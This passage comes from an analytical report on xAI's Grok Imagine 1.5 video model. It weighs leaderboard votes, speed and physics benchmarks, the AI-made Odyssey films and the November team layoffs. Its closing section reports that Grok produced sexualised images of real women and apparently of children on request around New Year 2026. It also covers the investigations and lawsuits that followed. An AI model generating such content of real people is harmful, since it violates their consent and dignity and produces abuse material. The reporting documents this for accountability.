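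They agree less about the size of the gaps, which are about twice as large among the screened evaluators. Careless voting could be one reason, since random votes pull every result toward 50%. But about 42% of Arena's votes would have to be random to shrink a 73-point gap to 42 points, which is unlikely after Arena has removed suspicious voters. The harder prompts probably also widen the gaps between models.

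Sound is another likely reason. Arena's voters can hear the clips, but Artificial Analysis asks its evaluators to judge the audio through headphones. Arena's 26-point gap between Seedance 2.0 and version 1.5 falls between the gaps at Artificial Analysis, which are 9 points without sound and 54 to 80 points with it.

Resolution probably explains less of the difference. Arena lists version 1.5 at 720p, while the October evaluators apparently saw it at 1080p. The higher resolution should have helped it, but it did worse against the leading models with those evaluators than on Arena.

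The two sites' voters disagreed more about SkyReels V4, from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Version 1.5 was 27 points ahead of it at Artificial Analysis in August and 24 points behind it on Arena in December. They also disagreed at version 1.5's launch, when Arena's visitors put it level with Seedance 2.0 or slightly ahead. The King of Computer Media writer, who had seen only a few comparisons, thought, like the screened evaluators, that version 1.5 had not surpassed Seedance.

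### What preference votes leave out

Neither kind of vote measures reliability over many attempts. Suppose one model always makes a slightly dull clip, while another makes a superb clip half the time and a ruined one otherwise. Each could win 50% of its votes against the same middling rival and get the same rating. An advertiser with a deadline might prefer the first model, while a film-maker who can discard half the takes would want the second.

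The votes also provide little evidence about long scenes. Version 1.5 can make clips of up to 15 seconds, but Artificial Analysis shows its evaluators only 10-second clips. Some of its prompts specify several shots, but always within one clip.

A high rating doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job, because one clip wins the vote even when both are unusable. Journalists at the news site The Markup asked leading AI platforms for videos of particular dances, and none of the results showed the right dance (*How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos*, 2026). The test took place before version 1.5 existed, but in a vote between two of those videos, one model would still have gained points for the wrong dance.

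The firm's rankings by use case and capability can help with this, although a buyer's job may be narrower than any of the categories. *SpaceXAI* (2026), a page on OpenRouter, which resells access to AI models, lists widely varying results for version 1.5 on 12 fixed prompts. The model tied for first of 28 at keeping a shop sign readable as the camera approached, but tied for 22nd both at keeping a crowd perfectly still and at having a woman walk behind a pillar and come out in the same clothes.

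Those three prompts had no starting picture, so xAI's image generator may have affected the results. On two others that supplied one, version 1.5 tied for first of 26 when a person had to turn and walk out of the frame, and for 25th of 27 when steam had to drift from a mug while everything else stayed still. One prompt of each kind is weak evidence, but a company animating product photographs should probably test a few of its own before relying on either leaderboard.

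## Measurements of speed, physics and sound

In its June 16 announcement, xAI made three claims about performance that outsiders could test. It said version 1.5 Fast makes a 6-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the previous model. It also said that moving shapes warp less and have "more believable weight and momentum", and that speech is clearer and better synchronised. xAI did not explain how it had tested these claims.

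There is little outside evidence to check these claims against. Waiting times are available for version 1.5, but apparently not for 1.5 Fast. No academic benchmark of physics or sound appears to include version 1.5, so the physics claim relies on xAI's own statements and general preference votes.

### Speed

xAI wrote that 1.5 Fast "almost doubles generation speed", which is generous. Going from 40 seconds to 25 makes a model 1.6 times as fast, and the old time would have to be 50 seconds for the speed to double. The gain is still useful, since someone who makes four takes one after another waits 100 seconds instead of at least 160.

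The outside timings come from Artificial Analysis, the reseller OpenRouter and Lightricks, the company that makes the rival LTX models:

| Who measured | Version | Clip | Wait | Wait per second of video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 1.5 Fast | 6 seconds, 720p | About 25 s | 4.2 s |
| xAI | "Previous model" | 6 seconds, 720p | Over 40 s | Over 6.7 s |
| Artificial Analysis | 1.0, through the API | Probably 5 seconds, 720p | 110 s | About 22 s |
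| Lightricks | 1.5, through an API | 10 seconds, probably 720p | 63 s | 6.3 s |
| OpenRouter | 1.5, through the API | Whatever customers requested | 33 s | Unknown |

The last column looks like a ranking, but these timings differ in too many ways for that.

The 110-second figure comes from *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, which doesn't give the length of the clip. Artificial Analysis' *LTX-2 Pro Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis*, a page from March, defines generation time as the wait for a 5-second clip at 720p. It marks each model that the firm had to run with other settings, and version 1.0 isn't marked. So Artificial Analysis probably waited 110 seconds for a 5-second clip, one second shorter than the clip xAI says took a little over 40 seconds.

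Both figures could still be right. Under its current rules, Artificial Analysis counts the time from sending the request to downloading the finished file, including any time in a queue. xAI may have counted only the time its computers spent generating. xAI was also describing its website and apps, where it could have given requests more computing power than in the API. It may also have made version 1.0 faster between the two measurements.

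In early September, OpenRouter listed a median wait of 32.64 seconds from request to result for version 1.5. That figure mixes different kinds of clip, and if most customers used xAI's default of 8 seconds at 480p, it is a poor guide to waits at 720p. OpenRouter also put the model's availability over three days at 99.04%, equivalent to about 41 minutes of failed service.

Lightricks published the most useful comparison, because it gave several models the same image-to-video task when it released LTX-2.5. Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, reports that the clips were 10 seconds long and that Lightricks measured its rivals' APIs end to end, which normally includes the queue. The figures below combine Runpod's account with DataNorth's *LTX releases LTX-2.5*:

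| Model | Wait for a 10-second clip |
| --- | --- |
| LTX-2.5, through Lightricks' API at 1080p | 23.7 s |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 52 s |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 63 s |
| Veo 3.1 (8-second clip) | 70 s |
| MiniMax H3 | 180 s |
| Seedance 2.0 | 196 s |
| FLUX 3 | 259 s |
| Seedance 2.5 | 317 s |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 398 s |

Lightricks markets LTX-2.5 as fast, so the time it reports for its own model deserves some caution. It had less reason to favour one rival over another, and a model that takes 63 seconds is very likely faster than one that takes 196. Version 1.5 was 11 seconds slower than Gemini Omni Flash, but that result is less certain because heavy traffic at either company could reverse it.

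LTX-2.5 was 2.7 times as fast as version 1.5 when run through its own API. Lightricks also quotes 6.8 seconds for LTX-2.5 on two of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which would make it nine times as fast, but that comparison is between a private machine and a shared service.

The 63 seconds can't simply be scaled down to a 6-second clip and compared with xAI's 25, because the result depends on how the wait grows with length:

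- If the wait is proportional to length, a 6-second clip takes 0.6 × 63, or about 38 seconds.
- If 20 seconds go on uploading, queueing and downloading whatever the length, and only the other 43 shrink, it takes 20 + 0.6 × 43, or about 46 seconds.
- If the wait is all computation and grows with the square of the length, as it does when a model compares every part of a clip with every other part, it takes 0.36 × 63, or about 23 seconds.

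xAI's 25 seconds falls inside that range, so Lightricks' test neither supports nor contradicts it. Lightricks also timed a model in an API, and xAI's claim is about the Fast variant on its website and in its apps.

Artificial Analysis is unlikely to settle the matter, because it times only services that developers can call, and 1.5 Fast is not one of them. As with the firm's prices, readers need to check which clip size each timing on its comparison page refers to, because the larger of its two standard clips has 4.5 times as many pixels as the smaller.

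### How researchers test physics

Unlike a preference vote, a physics test asks whether particular things happened in the clip. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?*, wrote 321 prompts for models that generate picture and sound together. They used three kinds of scene:

- Nothing about the scene changes. A spinning coin, for example, should keep ringing like metal.
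- An action changes the sound. When a hand turns up a volume knob, the music should get louder.
- The surroundings change. A ringing alarm clock should sound muffled once it is inside a foam-lined box.

Each prompt had its own set of yes-or-no statements, 2,763 in total. Some covered whether the picture and sound contained what the prompt described. Others covered whether the picture and sound each obeyed physics and whether they fitted the same event. Three of ten trained annotators judged each 8-second clip, and the majority decided each statement. A clip failed on physics if any physics statement received a "no".

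The researchers tested seven models. These are the results for the best four on the 268 prompts that describe physically possible events:

| Model | Picture matches prompt | Picture obeys physics | Sound obeys physics | Picture and sound agree | Passes all three physics tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 | 94.0% | 84.0% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 92.5% | 71.6% | 48.9% | 55.6% | 34.3% |
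| Veo 3.1 | 87.7% | 51.9% | 42.5% | 42.2% | 21.6% |
| LTX-2.3 | 51.9% | 29.5% | 20.9% | 23.9% | 9.7% |

Veo 3.1 nearly always showed what the prompt described, but almost four in five of its clips violated the laws of physics at some point. A viewer who checked only for the right objects would miss most of these failures.

Scenes with an action were harder than steady ones. Seedance's pass rate on physics fell from 73.2% to 55.2%, and Veo's from 31.5% to 12.4%. This matters for image-to-video because the starting image already supplies the objects and setting, so the model mainly has to get the changes right.

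The other 53 prompts asked for impossible events, such as thunder before lightning or a barking cat, and a clip passed if it broke physics as requested. Seedance passed only 20.8% of the time, which the researchers attribute to a tendency toward realistic physics that prompts can't override. So a model that renders momentum realistically may be a poor choice for a cartoon.

Cui and colleagues did not test any Grok model, and version 1.5's preference ratings are a poor guide to how it would have scored. In October, the screened evaluators at Artificial Analysis rated it 54 points below Seedance 2.0 and 39 above Veo 3.1. Those ratings might suggest a physics pass rate between 22% and 66%, but that range is too wide to be of much use, and it is doubtful because ratings and physics scores don't always agree. The same evaluators rated Veo 3.1 above Kling 3.0 Pro, but Veo did much worse in the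 physics test than Kling 3.0 Omni, a model related to Pro.

Version 1.5 now accepts text-only prompts, so the benchmark could be run on it. But a mistake such as the six-handed alarm clock that one of the tested models drew could then come from xAI's image generator.

A small improvement between versions 1.0 and 1.5 could also go unnoticed. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their prompts, the physics scores had a standard deviation of up to 3 percentage points. If the errors for two models are independent, a difference of less than about 8 points between their scores could be due to chance.

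Paying people to judge the clips is a bigger obstacle than generating them, since evaluating the seven models took about 58,000 judgments. Cui and colleagues therefore built an automatic judge from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and tools that measure loudness, pitch and echo. It agreed with the human majority 78.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a judge without the tools. That is accurate enough to rank models roughly correctly, but not to trust its judgment of a single clip.

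### Sound, and the "Grok-3" result

Older automatic measures of synchronisation detect when the right sound plays slightly early or late, but generated clips can also have the wrong sound or none at all. A plastic cup may land on a carpet with the sound of breaking glass, or a dog may bark silently.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Time Shifts*, trained an AI judge to recognise these failures. They had ten models generate a soundtrack for each of 2,267 real five-second videos. Twenty people, in three groups, then chose which of two soundtracks fitted the video better, making about 306,000 choices in all. The judge learned from these choices to score a single clip without comparing it with another.

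On 500 videos held out from training, the judge ranked 72.4% of pairs the same way people did. The best existing measure got 69.4%, and guessing would get 50%.

The researchers then used it for SyncBench, a set of 185 text prompts about physical events. They ran the prompts on Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Wan 2.6, Vidu Q3, LTX-2 and a model they label "Grok-3". The judge scored Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 highest and LTX-2 clearly lower. The researchers chart the scores but do not discuss Grok's result.

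"Grok-3" is almost certainly not version 1.5. Grok-3 is one of xAI's chatbot models, not a video model. The paper's web references for rival video models give an access date of March 1, three months before version 1.5 appeared. The paper also cites work from as late as June, so that date isn't conclusive, but version 1.5 did not accept text-only prompts until July 31. The researchers most likely used version 1.0 or something older, and their result is not evidence about version 1.5.

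Even a high SyncBench score would be weak evidence of accurate lip movement, because the judge receives video at 140 by 140 pixels and 12 frames per second. Each frame lasts 83 milliseconds, and in a wide shot the speaker's mouth would be only a few pixels across.

The best outside evidence for xAI's claim about sound is still the voting at Artificial Analysis. Its August Elo ratings imply that evaluators would prefer version 1.5 to version 1.0 in 55% of comparisons with sound and 50.4% without it. The larger margin with sound is consistent with an improvement in audio, although the votes don't separate speech from music and effects.

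The same figures give little support to the claim about motion. If shapes warped much less in version 1.5, evaluators should have preferred its silent clips by a wider margin. Arena's voters did see a larger improvement, but they could apparently also hear the clips.

Artificial Analysis has category ratings, and its physics prompts cover things like fracture, heat and the way materials deform. A high rating in that category would be better evidence of accurate physics than the overall score, but voters may still prefer a dramatic fall even if the object falls at the wrong speed.

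### Hands-on tests of version 1.5

OpenRouter's set of 12 fixed prompts is the closest thing to a standard test of version 1.5. The model did very well on some tasks and badly on others.

Some of OpenRouter's prompts have a clear right answer, which is an advantage over voting. In one, a traffic light has to turn from red to green and then to amber while nothing else moves. OpenRouter ranked version 1.0 in 27th place out of 28 on this prompt, but that doesn't show how version 1.5 would do.

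Alpha Mom's bridge-jump comparison, which ranked version 1.5 last, directly challenges the claim about weight and momentum, but it used only one prompt.

Vargas (2026), in *Grok’s AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, complained of "interchangeable faces and robotic performances" in a film made with Grok Imagine. This is a critic's impression of a finished film, and its starting images, script and editing also affect how the characters come across.

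No careful published test of version 1.5 seems to cover hands, lip movement or fidelity to the starting image.

xAI's claims compare two of its own models, so the most direct test would animate the same stills with both and have people check each clip without knowing which model made it. With 100 stills and 6-second clips at 720p, the video would cost about $127 at June's prices: $85 for version 1.5 and $42 for version 1.0.

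## Films made with the model, its use, and the cuts to its team

The best-known films made with Grok Imagine since version 1.5 came out are a trailer and a seven-minute episode based on Homer's *Odyssey*. A film can reveal things that a vote on a single clip can't, such as whether a character looks the same from shot to shot. But each film is one result from one maker, so it is weak evidence of what most users get.

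### The June trailer

David Thompson, who posts online as Heavy Pulp, made the trailer. On June 16 xAI wrote that he had made it "entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5" and published a behind-the-scenes video about it. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood* (2026), the trailer runs a little over two minutes and has 36 shots. It opens with a concept board for the *Odyssey* as a 1970s Hollywood epic, with classical framing and the look of 35mm film. The shots include a bloodied helmet on a battlefield, charging chariots and a warrior's grief-stricken speech on a rocking ship.

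"Entirely" can't be literally true if it refers to the video model alone, because in June version 1.5 needed a starting image for every clip. Thompson must have got his stills from somewhere else, probably xAI's image generator, and someone had to choose the best takes and cut them together. This process fits the shot-by-shot method that xAI had recommended on June 3. The sample prompt in that announcement describes a helmet scene so close to one of the trailer's shots that xAI may have taken it from Thompson's project.

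A user of The Talent Manager, a job site for people in television, described a similar process in more detail. The user made a car chase with the free version of Grok before version 1.5 came out:

1. Make pictures of the characters and props from every angle, and do the same for the settings.
2. Have Grok combine them into a still for each shot.
3. Animate each still with a detailed prompt.
4. Edit the clips together and generate any shots that turn out to be missing.
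5. Add sound effects and music.

The work took less than 24 hours. The user presented the film as a Grok project and made 99% of the chase with Grok, but used Kling, another company's model, for a few shots.

Tomorrow's World Today (2026) praised Thompson's trailer for keeping faces and styles consistent and for sound that matched the action, but called the result "not perfect yet". The consistency comes partly from the stills. Each clip starts from its own picture, so the hero looks the same in shot 20 as in shot 5 only if the two pictures match. The video model then has to preserve the face until the next cut. The trailer has 36 shots in just over two minutes, so each lasts about 3.5 seconds on average, well short of the 15-second limit.

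Teslarati, which mainly covers Musk's companies, also praised the "believable weight and motion" of the fighting. xAI used nearly the same phrase to advertise the model, and the article doesn't compare the trailer with anything made on version 1.0.

Some coverage describes an *Iliad* trailer instead. Indiantelevision.com's *Elon Musk’s xAI-generated Iliad trailer takes a swipe at Nolan’s Odyssey* (2026) reported that Heavy Pulp's film shows Achilles leading his troops and the Greeks building the Trojan Horse, and that Musk asked him, "Want to make a full movie?" This could be a separate film, or the same one under the wrong title, since the horse appears in the *Odyssey* but not the *Iliad*.

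### Why a good trailer doesn't reveal the failure rate

The trailer is good evidence that a skilled person could get 36 usable shots out of Grok Imagine in June. It doesn't show how many attempts failed.

Suppose Thompson used 6-second clips at 720p, which cost $0.85 each through the API. This is how many he would have needed, on average, for different success rates:

| Share of takes good enough to use | Clips needed for 36 shots | Cost |
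| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 72 | $61 |
| 25% | 144 | $122 |
| 5% | 720 | $612 |
| 1% | 3,600 | $3,060 |

The audience would see the same two minutes in every case. A company promoting a new model could afford to generate even 3,600 clips, and someone could watch them all in six hours. But a 1% success rate would be useless to a small business that wants one product video by the afternoon.

xAI also chose which film to promote. If 200 people made trailers with the preview and xAI featured the best one, typical results could be much worse. The announcement doesn't say how xAI found Thompson or whether it paid him.

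### From "watchable" films to a series

Musk had been predicting AI films for months before the trailer, and the promise became more specific over time:

| Date | Promise or release |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Musk predicts a "watchable" film by the end of 2026 and "really good" ones in 2027 |
| June 17, 2026 | Musk shares the trailer and predicts full films by the end of the year |
| July 22, 2026 | Musk promises a full-length *Odyssey* by the end of the year |
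| October 23, 2026 | Grok Imagine releases seven minutes as the first episode of a series |

The October 2025 forecast, reported in Ganguly's *Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year*, came with the release of version 0.9. The July promise followed the success of Christopher Nolan's *Odyssey*, which Musk had attacked for casting nonwhite and transgender actors. Musk wrote that Grok Imagine's version would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer", according to AInauten's *Elon Musk says Grok Imagine will make ‘historically accurate’ AI adaptation*.

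As of early December, the July promise is unfulfilled, and no second episode appears to have come out. The US film academy counts a film as a feature if it runs longer than 40 minutes, and the first episode is less than a fifth of that length. Some headlines gave Musk more credit. *Elon Musk Has Followed Through on His Threat to Remake ‘The Odyssey’* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes the promise in its text as only "partially acted upon".

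At the trailer's pace, a 90-minute film would have about 1,540 shots. If one take in four were usable, the clips would cost around $5,200 at 720p, so their price is not the obstacle. In July, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* identified the harder problem, which is making a feature coherent with tools that are best at short clips.

Other film-makers have finished an AI-made feature. *Odysseus: The Fall*, about the same hero as Nolan's film, came out at almost the same time. Its makers used tools such as Kling and the image generator Nano Banana, and spent a fraction of Nolan's $250 million, according to Generative AI Art's *Odysseus*. So it was already possible in July to make a full-length film from short AI clips, whatever its quality. Musk's deadline was ambitious mainly because it left five months to write, generate and edit one.

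### The seven-minute episode

The Grok Imagine account credited the episode to Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker, and offered a production walkthrough if viewers wanted one, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). Loupia (2026) wrote in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* that Walker and the studio edited it from footage generated by Grok Imagine. Because each clip is limited to 15 seconds, a seven-minute episode needs at least 28 clips, and probably many more.

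None of these accounts gives the model version. It was most likely version 1.5, which was xAI's main video model by then and had accepted reference images since July 31, which would help keep the characters consistent. But version 1.0 was still available, and only it could edit or extend videos. The episode is weaker evidence about version 1.5 than the June trailer, which xAI attributed to that version.

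TechCrunch's reviewer found the episode "not as spectacularly ugly as I'd expected", according to the copy in Ammon News' *Grok releases the first seven minutes of its AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026), and at moments could have believed that real actors were sailing on a real sea. The reviewer couldn't judge the historical accuracy, but pointed out that nobody speaks ancient Greek and that the narrator has the kind of British accent heard in fantasy video games.

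The main complaint was that the film is dull. A long voiceover delivers the backstory, and then a series of bearded men shout stilted lines. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *AI版《奥德赛》首七分钟发布，外媒评价：不如诺兰版有艺术性* (2026), adds that the reviewer found no momentum and no reason to care about the characters. The reviewer stayed attentive through nearly three hours of Nolan's film but was checking the remaining time on this one before it was half over.

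Most of these faults come from the writing and editing. A better video model would not shorten the voiceover or improve the lines. Vargas's complaint about interchangeable faces and robotic performances applies more to Grok Imagine, because the model generates speech and expressions, which make up much of the acting. Even so, the film-makers chose the starting images and which takes to keep.

The two films suggest that Grok Imagine is better suited to trailers than to drama. A trailer can jump between striking images every few seconds without developing a conversation. In a dramatic scene, the characters have to react to each other, and the audience has time to notice when they don't. But different people made the two films, so the difference could also be due to Thompson's skill.

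### How many videos people make

On February 2, xAI announced that Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, TechSpot reported. This is the only large usage figure for Grok Imagine, and it predates version 1.5. The paid API had been open for only the last few days of that period, so nearly all of the videos must have come from the apps and X.

The figure counts clips, not people. It could mean 12 million people making about 100 clips each, or 125 million making 10 each. A user who discards 19 clips and keeps one still adds 20 to the total. The figure also doesn't measure how many videos people watched or paid for.

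xAI does not appear to have published a newer count or one for version 1.5 alone. SpaceX's financial results don't fill the gap. Its AI segment had $7.56 billion in revenue, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to an October report by EconoTimes. But that growth can't be taken as growth in Grok Imagine, because SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

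### The November layoffs

The Information reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that in November SpaceX laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, within about a week. The team's head, Guodong Zhang, had already left in March.

The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported on November 13, in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, that a few employees had stayed to keep the product running and that it was still open to users. Again citing unnamed people, the site attributed the cuts to a shift of resources toward AI coding tools and Grok Bot, an agent product.

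SpaceX does not seem to have publicly confirmed or explained the layoffs. The later articles may not independently confirm them, since the brief in 钛媒体 relays an existing report. The Information's account is credible because it gives a specific number and unit, and no denial has surfaced. The exact number and the reasons are less certain than that SpaceX made large cuts.

Computing costs are a plausible motive for the cuts. Video takes far more computing than text, and a free clip may bring in no money, while SpaceX has customers who pay billions for the same chips. Udinmwen reported on November 26 that Musk had warned engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs, and had suggested that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI. Udinmwen also described Grok Imagine as one of the projects Musk had sidelined.

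In March, Musk promised to double down on video after OpenAI gave up on Sora, Bloomberg Law reported. But eight months later, SpaceX seems to have made much the same choice as OpenAI.

### Prospects for version 1.5

xAI was still selling version 1.5 through the API in late November, after the layoffs. The move of image and video generation into the Grok assistant, announced on November 14, may have been nearly finished before the cuts, so it is not strong evidence of continued development.

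A small staff can keep a finished model running, but training a new one takes researchers, data work and a lot of computing power. xAI does not appear to have announced a successor to version 1.5. Without one, the model will probably keep falling in the rankings even if its clips stay as good as they are now, because newer rivals caused nearly all of its fall on Arena.

Developers who rely on the model can reduce the risk by keeping their starting images and prompts. Most competing services can animate the same images, although developers would have to test the results again. Features such as xAI's preset voices would be harder to replace.

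The *Odyssey* series may also outlast the team. Wonder Studios, an outside studio, made the first episode and could make more with the existing model as long as xAI keeps it available and someone pays for them.

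## Misuse of Grok Imagine and the safeguards around version 1.5

The process that made the *Odyssey* films from pictures of invented people can also start from a photograph of a real person. Around New Year 2026, X users used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children on a huge scale, and investigations and lawsuits were still open in early December. Most of the evidence concerns still images made before version 1.5 existed, so it doesn't establish how that version behaves.

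### The risk in animating a photograph

A text-to-video model can usually depict a real person only if its training data included pictures of them, which protects most people who aren't famous. Image-to-video removes that protection because the user supplies the face, and one picture from a social network is enough. The clip also starts from a real photograph showing the person's own clothes and room, so a viewer who knows them has less reason to doubt it.

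Speech adds a different kind of harm, because a user could make a colleague appear to confess to theft or a relative appear to ask for money. Version 1.5 generates dialogue along with the video and doesn't need a recording of the person's voice. The invented voice could fool people who have never heard the person speak, though it may not fool close friends.

Consent is hard to check automatically because it isn't visible in a photograph. A request that is harmless when a woman uploads her own beach portrait is abusive when her former partner uploads the same picture. A company can avoid having to determine consent by refusing some results, such as nudity, for every real person. It can check the uploaded picture, the prompt and the finished clip. The clip takes the most work to check, since six seconds at 24 frames per second contain 144 pictures as well as sound.

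### The images made around New Year 2026

Grok offered image generation and editing to all users from December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), an Associated Press story. Users on X could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to alter the person's clothing, and Grok posted the result publicly. New Mexico alleges that Grok did this even with photographs of children, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

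Grok replied in public, so researchers could count the results. Computer Weekly reported that Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women, which works out to about 43% of all the images. "Minimal attire" is a broad category, and some of those people may have asked for the picture themselves.

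The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The 23,000 figure is the most widely quoted. Vergnolle (2026) uses it in an opinion piece, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, and writes that Grok made "at least" that many images of child sexual abuse.

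The group checked a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million and scaled up the result. Its estimate of 23,000 is 0.5% of the total, so the sample must have contained about 100 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500, so "at least 23,000" is too strong. Some of the images may also fall outside the legal definition of abuse material. Still, even the low end of the range is almost 1,700 images a day.

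Both studies covered images on X, not ones that people made privately in the Grok app, and neither measured how often Grok Imagine made abusive videos.

### What xAI restricted, and what remained

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. xAI first responded by limiting Grok's image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this "simply made that generation profitable".

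On January 14, xAI went further and restricted image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). Delouya reported in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* that xAI said Grok would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing" on X. Ashley St. Clair, who has a son with Musk, sued xAI over explicit images that she said Grok had made of her.

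Virginia alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, where xAI later released version 1.5 Fast. A restriction on the Grok account on X would not have been enough to protect people from images made there.

In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, including images of at least one member of the US Congress. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that the material included videos made with Grok Imagine and that some of it looked photorealistic. After WIRED contacted xAI, some of the material became unavailable, and X deleted some posts. InternetUA also describes Grok's filters as much weaker than ChatGPT's, but gives no test results.

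The videos on the website were almost certainly not from version 1.5. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) covered WIRED's findings on June 12, four days before xAI put version 1.5 Fast on the website.

WIRED's findings are also stronger evidence about the removal of deepfakes than about their generation. A deepfake still online in June could have been made before the January restrictions, and dozens of examples can't show how often Grok refused requests to make them.

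Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar view in preliminary findings at about the same time. The commissioner said that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in protections from the start, and that there was not yet evidence that the new restrictions worked.

Grok's safeguards may have improved somewhat by September. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian report on investigations by The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, said X had restricted Grok more tightly but still could not control what users posted. This is a general judgment about Grok, not a measured refusal rate.

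### Investigations in Britain and the European Union

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act requires services like X to take proportionate measures against illegal content. Ofcom is also considering whether X updated its risk assessment before significantly changing its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

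Ofcom welcomed xAI's January restrictions but continued its investigation. In October it began deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had also found that some users could reach pornography without verifying their age. X changed its systems to block them, so Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints.

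The next formal step is a provisional decision, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has its own investigation.

The European Commission opened its investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission had not decided the case by December 3, when Vergnolle's article appeared.

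Vergnolle mainly criticizes X for publishing three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, depending on which of its three variants people use. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

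Scope may matter more for version 1.5 than the fine. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X would have to consider the risks of Grok's video tools even when people use them outside the social network. If it counts only the Grok account on X, videos made on grok.com could stay outside X's risk reports until someone posts them on X. Vergnolle's argument is reasonable, but the Commission has not yet adopted it.

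### Lawsuits in the United States

A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI in January, according to Morristown Minute's *New Jersey joins 35-state coalition*. They asked how the company would stop Grok from producing intimate images without consent, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). That control would help people whose photographs are on X, but not those whose pictures a user has saved and uploaded elsewhere.

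California had gone further, sending xAI a cease-and-desist letter that gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Arizona opened an investigation. Baltimore sued in March, according to Stempel's (2026) Reuters report, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’*. Three states followed late in the year.

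| Authority | Action | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom | Investigation of X | Entered its decision stage in October |
| European Commission | DSA investigation of X | Undecided on December 3 |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigation of xAI | Preliminary findings in June |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer-protection lawsuits | Filed on November 23 |
| New Mexico | Consumer-protection lawsuit | Filed on December 1 |

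The state lawsuits use consumer-protection law, so they cover the companies' promises as well as Grok's output. Virginia alleges that X misled people in January about how far its new restrictions went. It also alleges that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and few limits on sexual content, and that the companies marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity.

New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the companies about abuse material, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The state says Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children who live there. It also alleges that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent. This allegation is consistent with SpaceX's description of X as a "data engine" for its AI, but it remains unproven and doesn't establish what version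 1.5 was trained on.

The fines per violation are small for a company of this size. New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation, and Virginia is seeking $2,500. At New Mexico's rate, 50 images would cost $250,000 if the court counted each image once. The total would be much larger if the court counted, for instance, each misled consumer. New Mexico also wants the defendants to give up profits and change their practices, which could cost them more.

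SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok, InternetUA reported. Clubic puts the amount at more than €460 million and links all of it to Grok. InternetUA's account is safer to rely on, because only part of the money may be for deepfake cases.

The company, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied to the November lawsuits by saying that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok. It said it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", closes or restricts offending accounts, and notifies the police.

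### New laws that cover video

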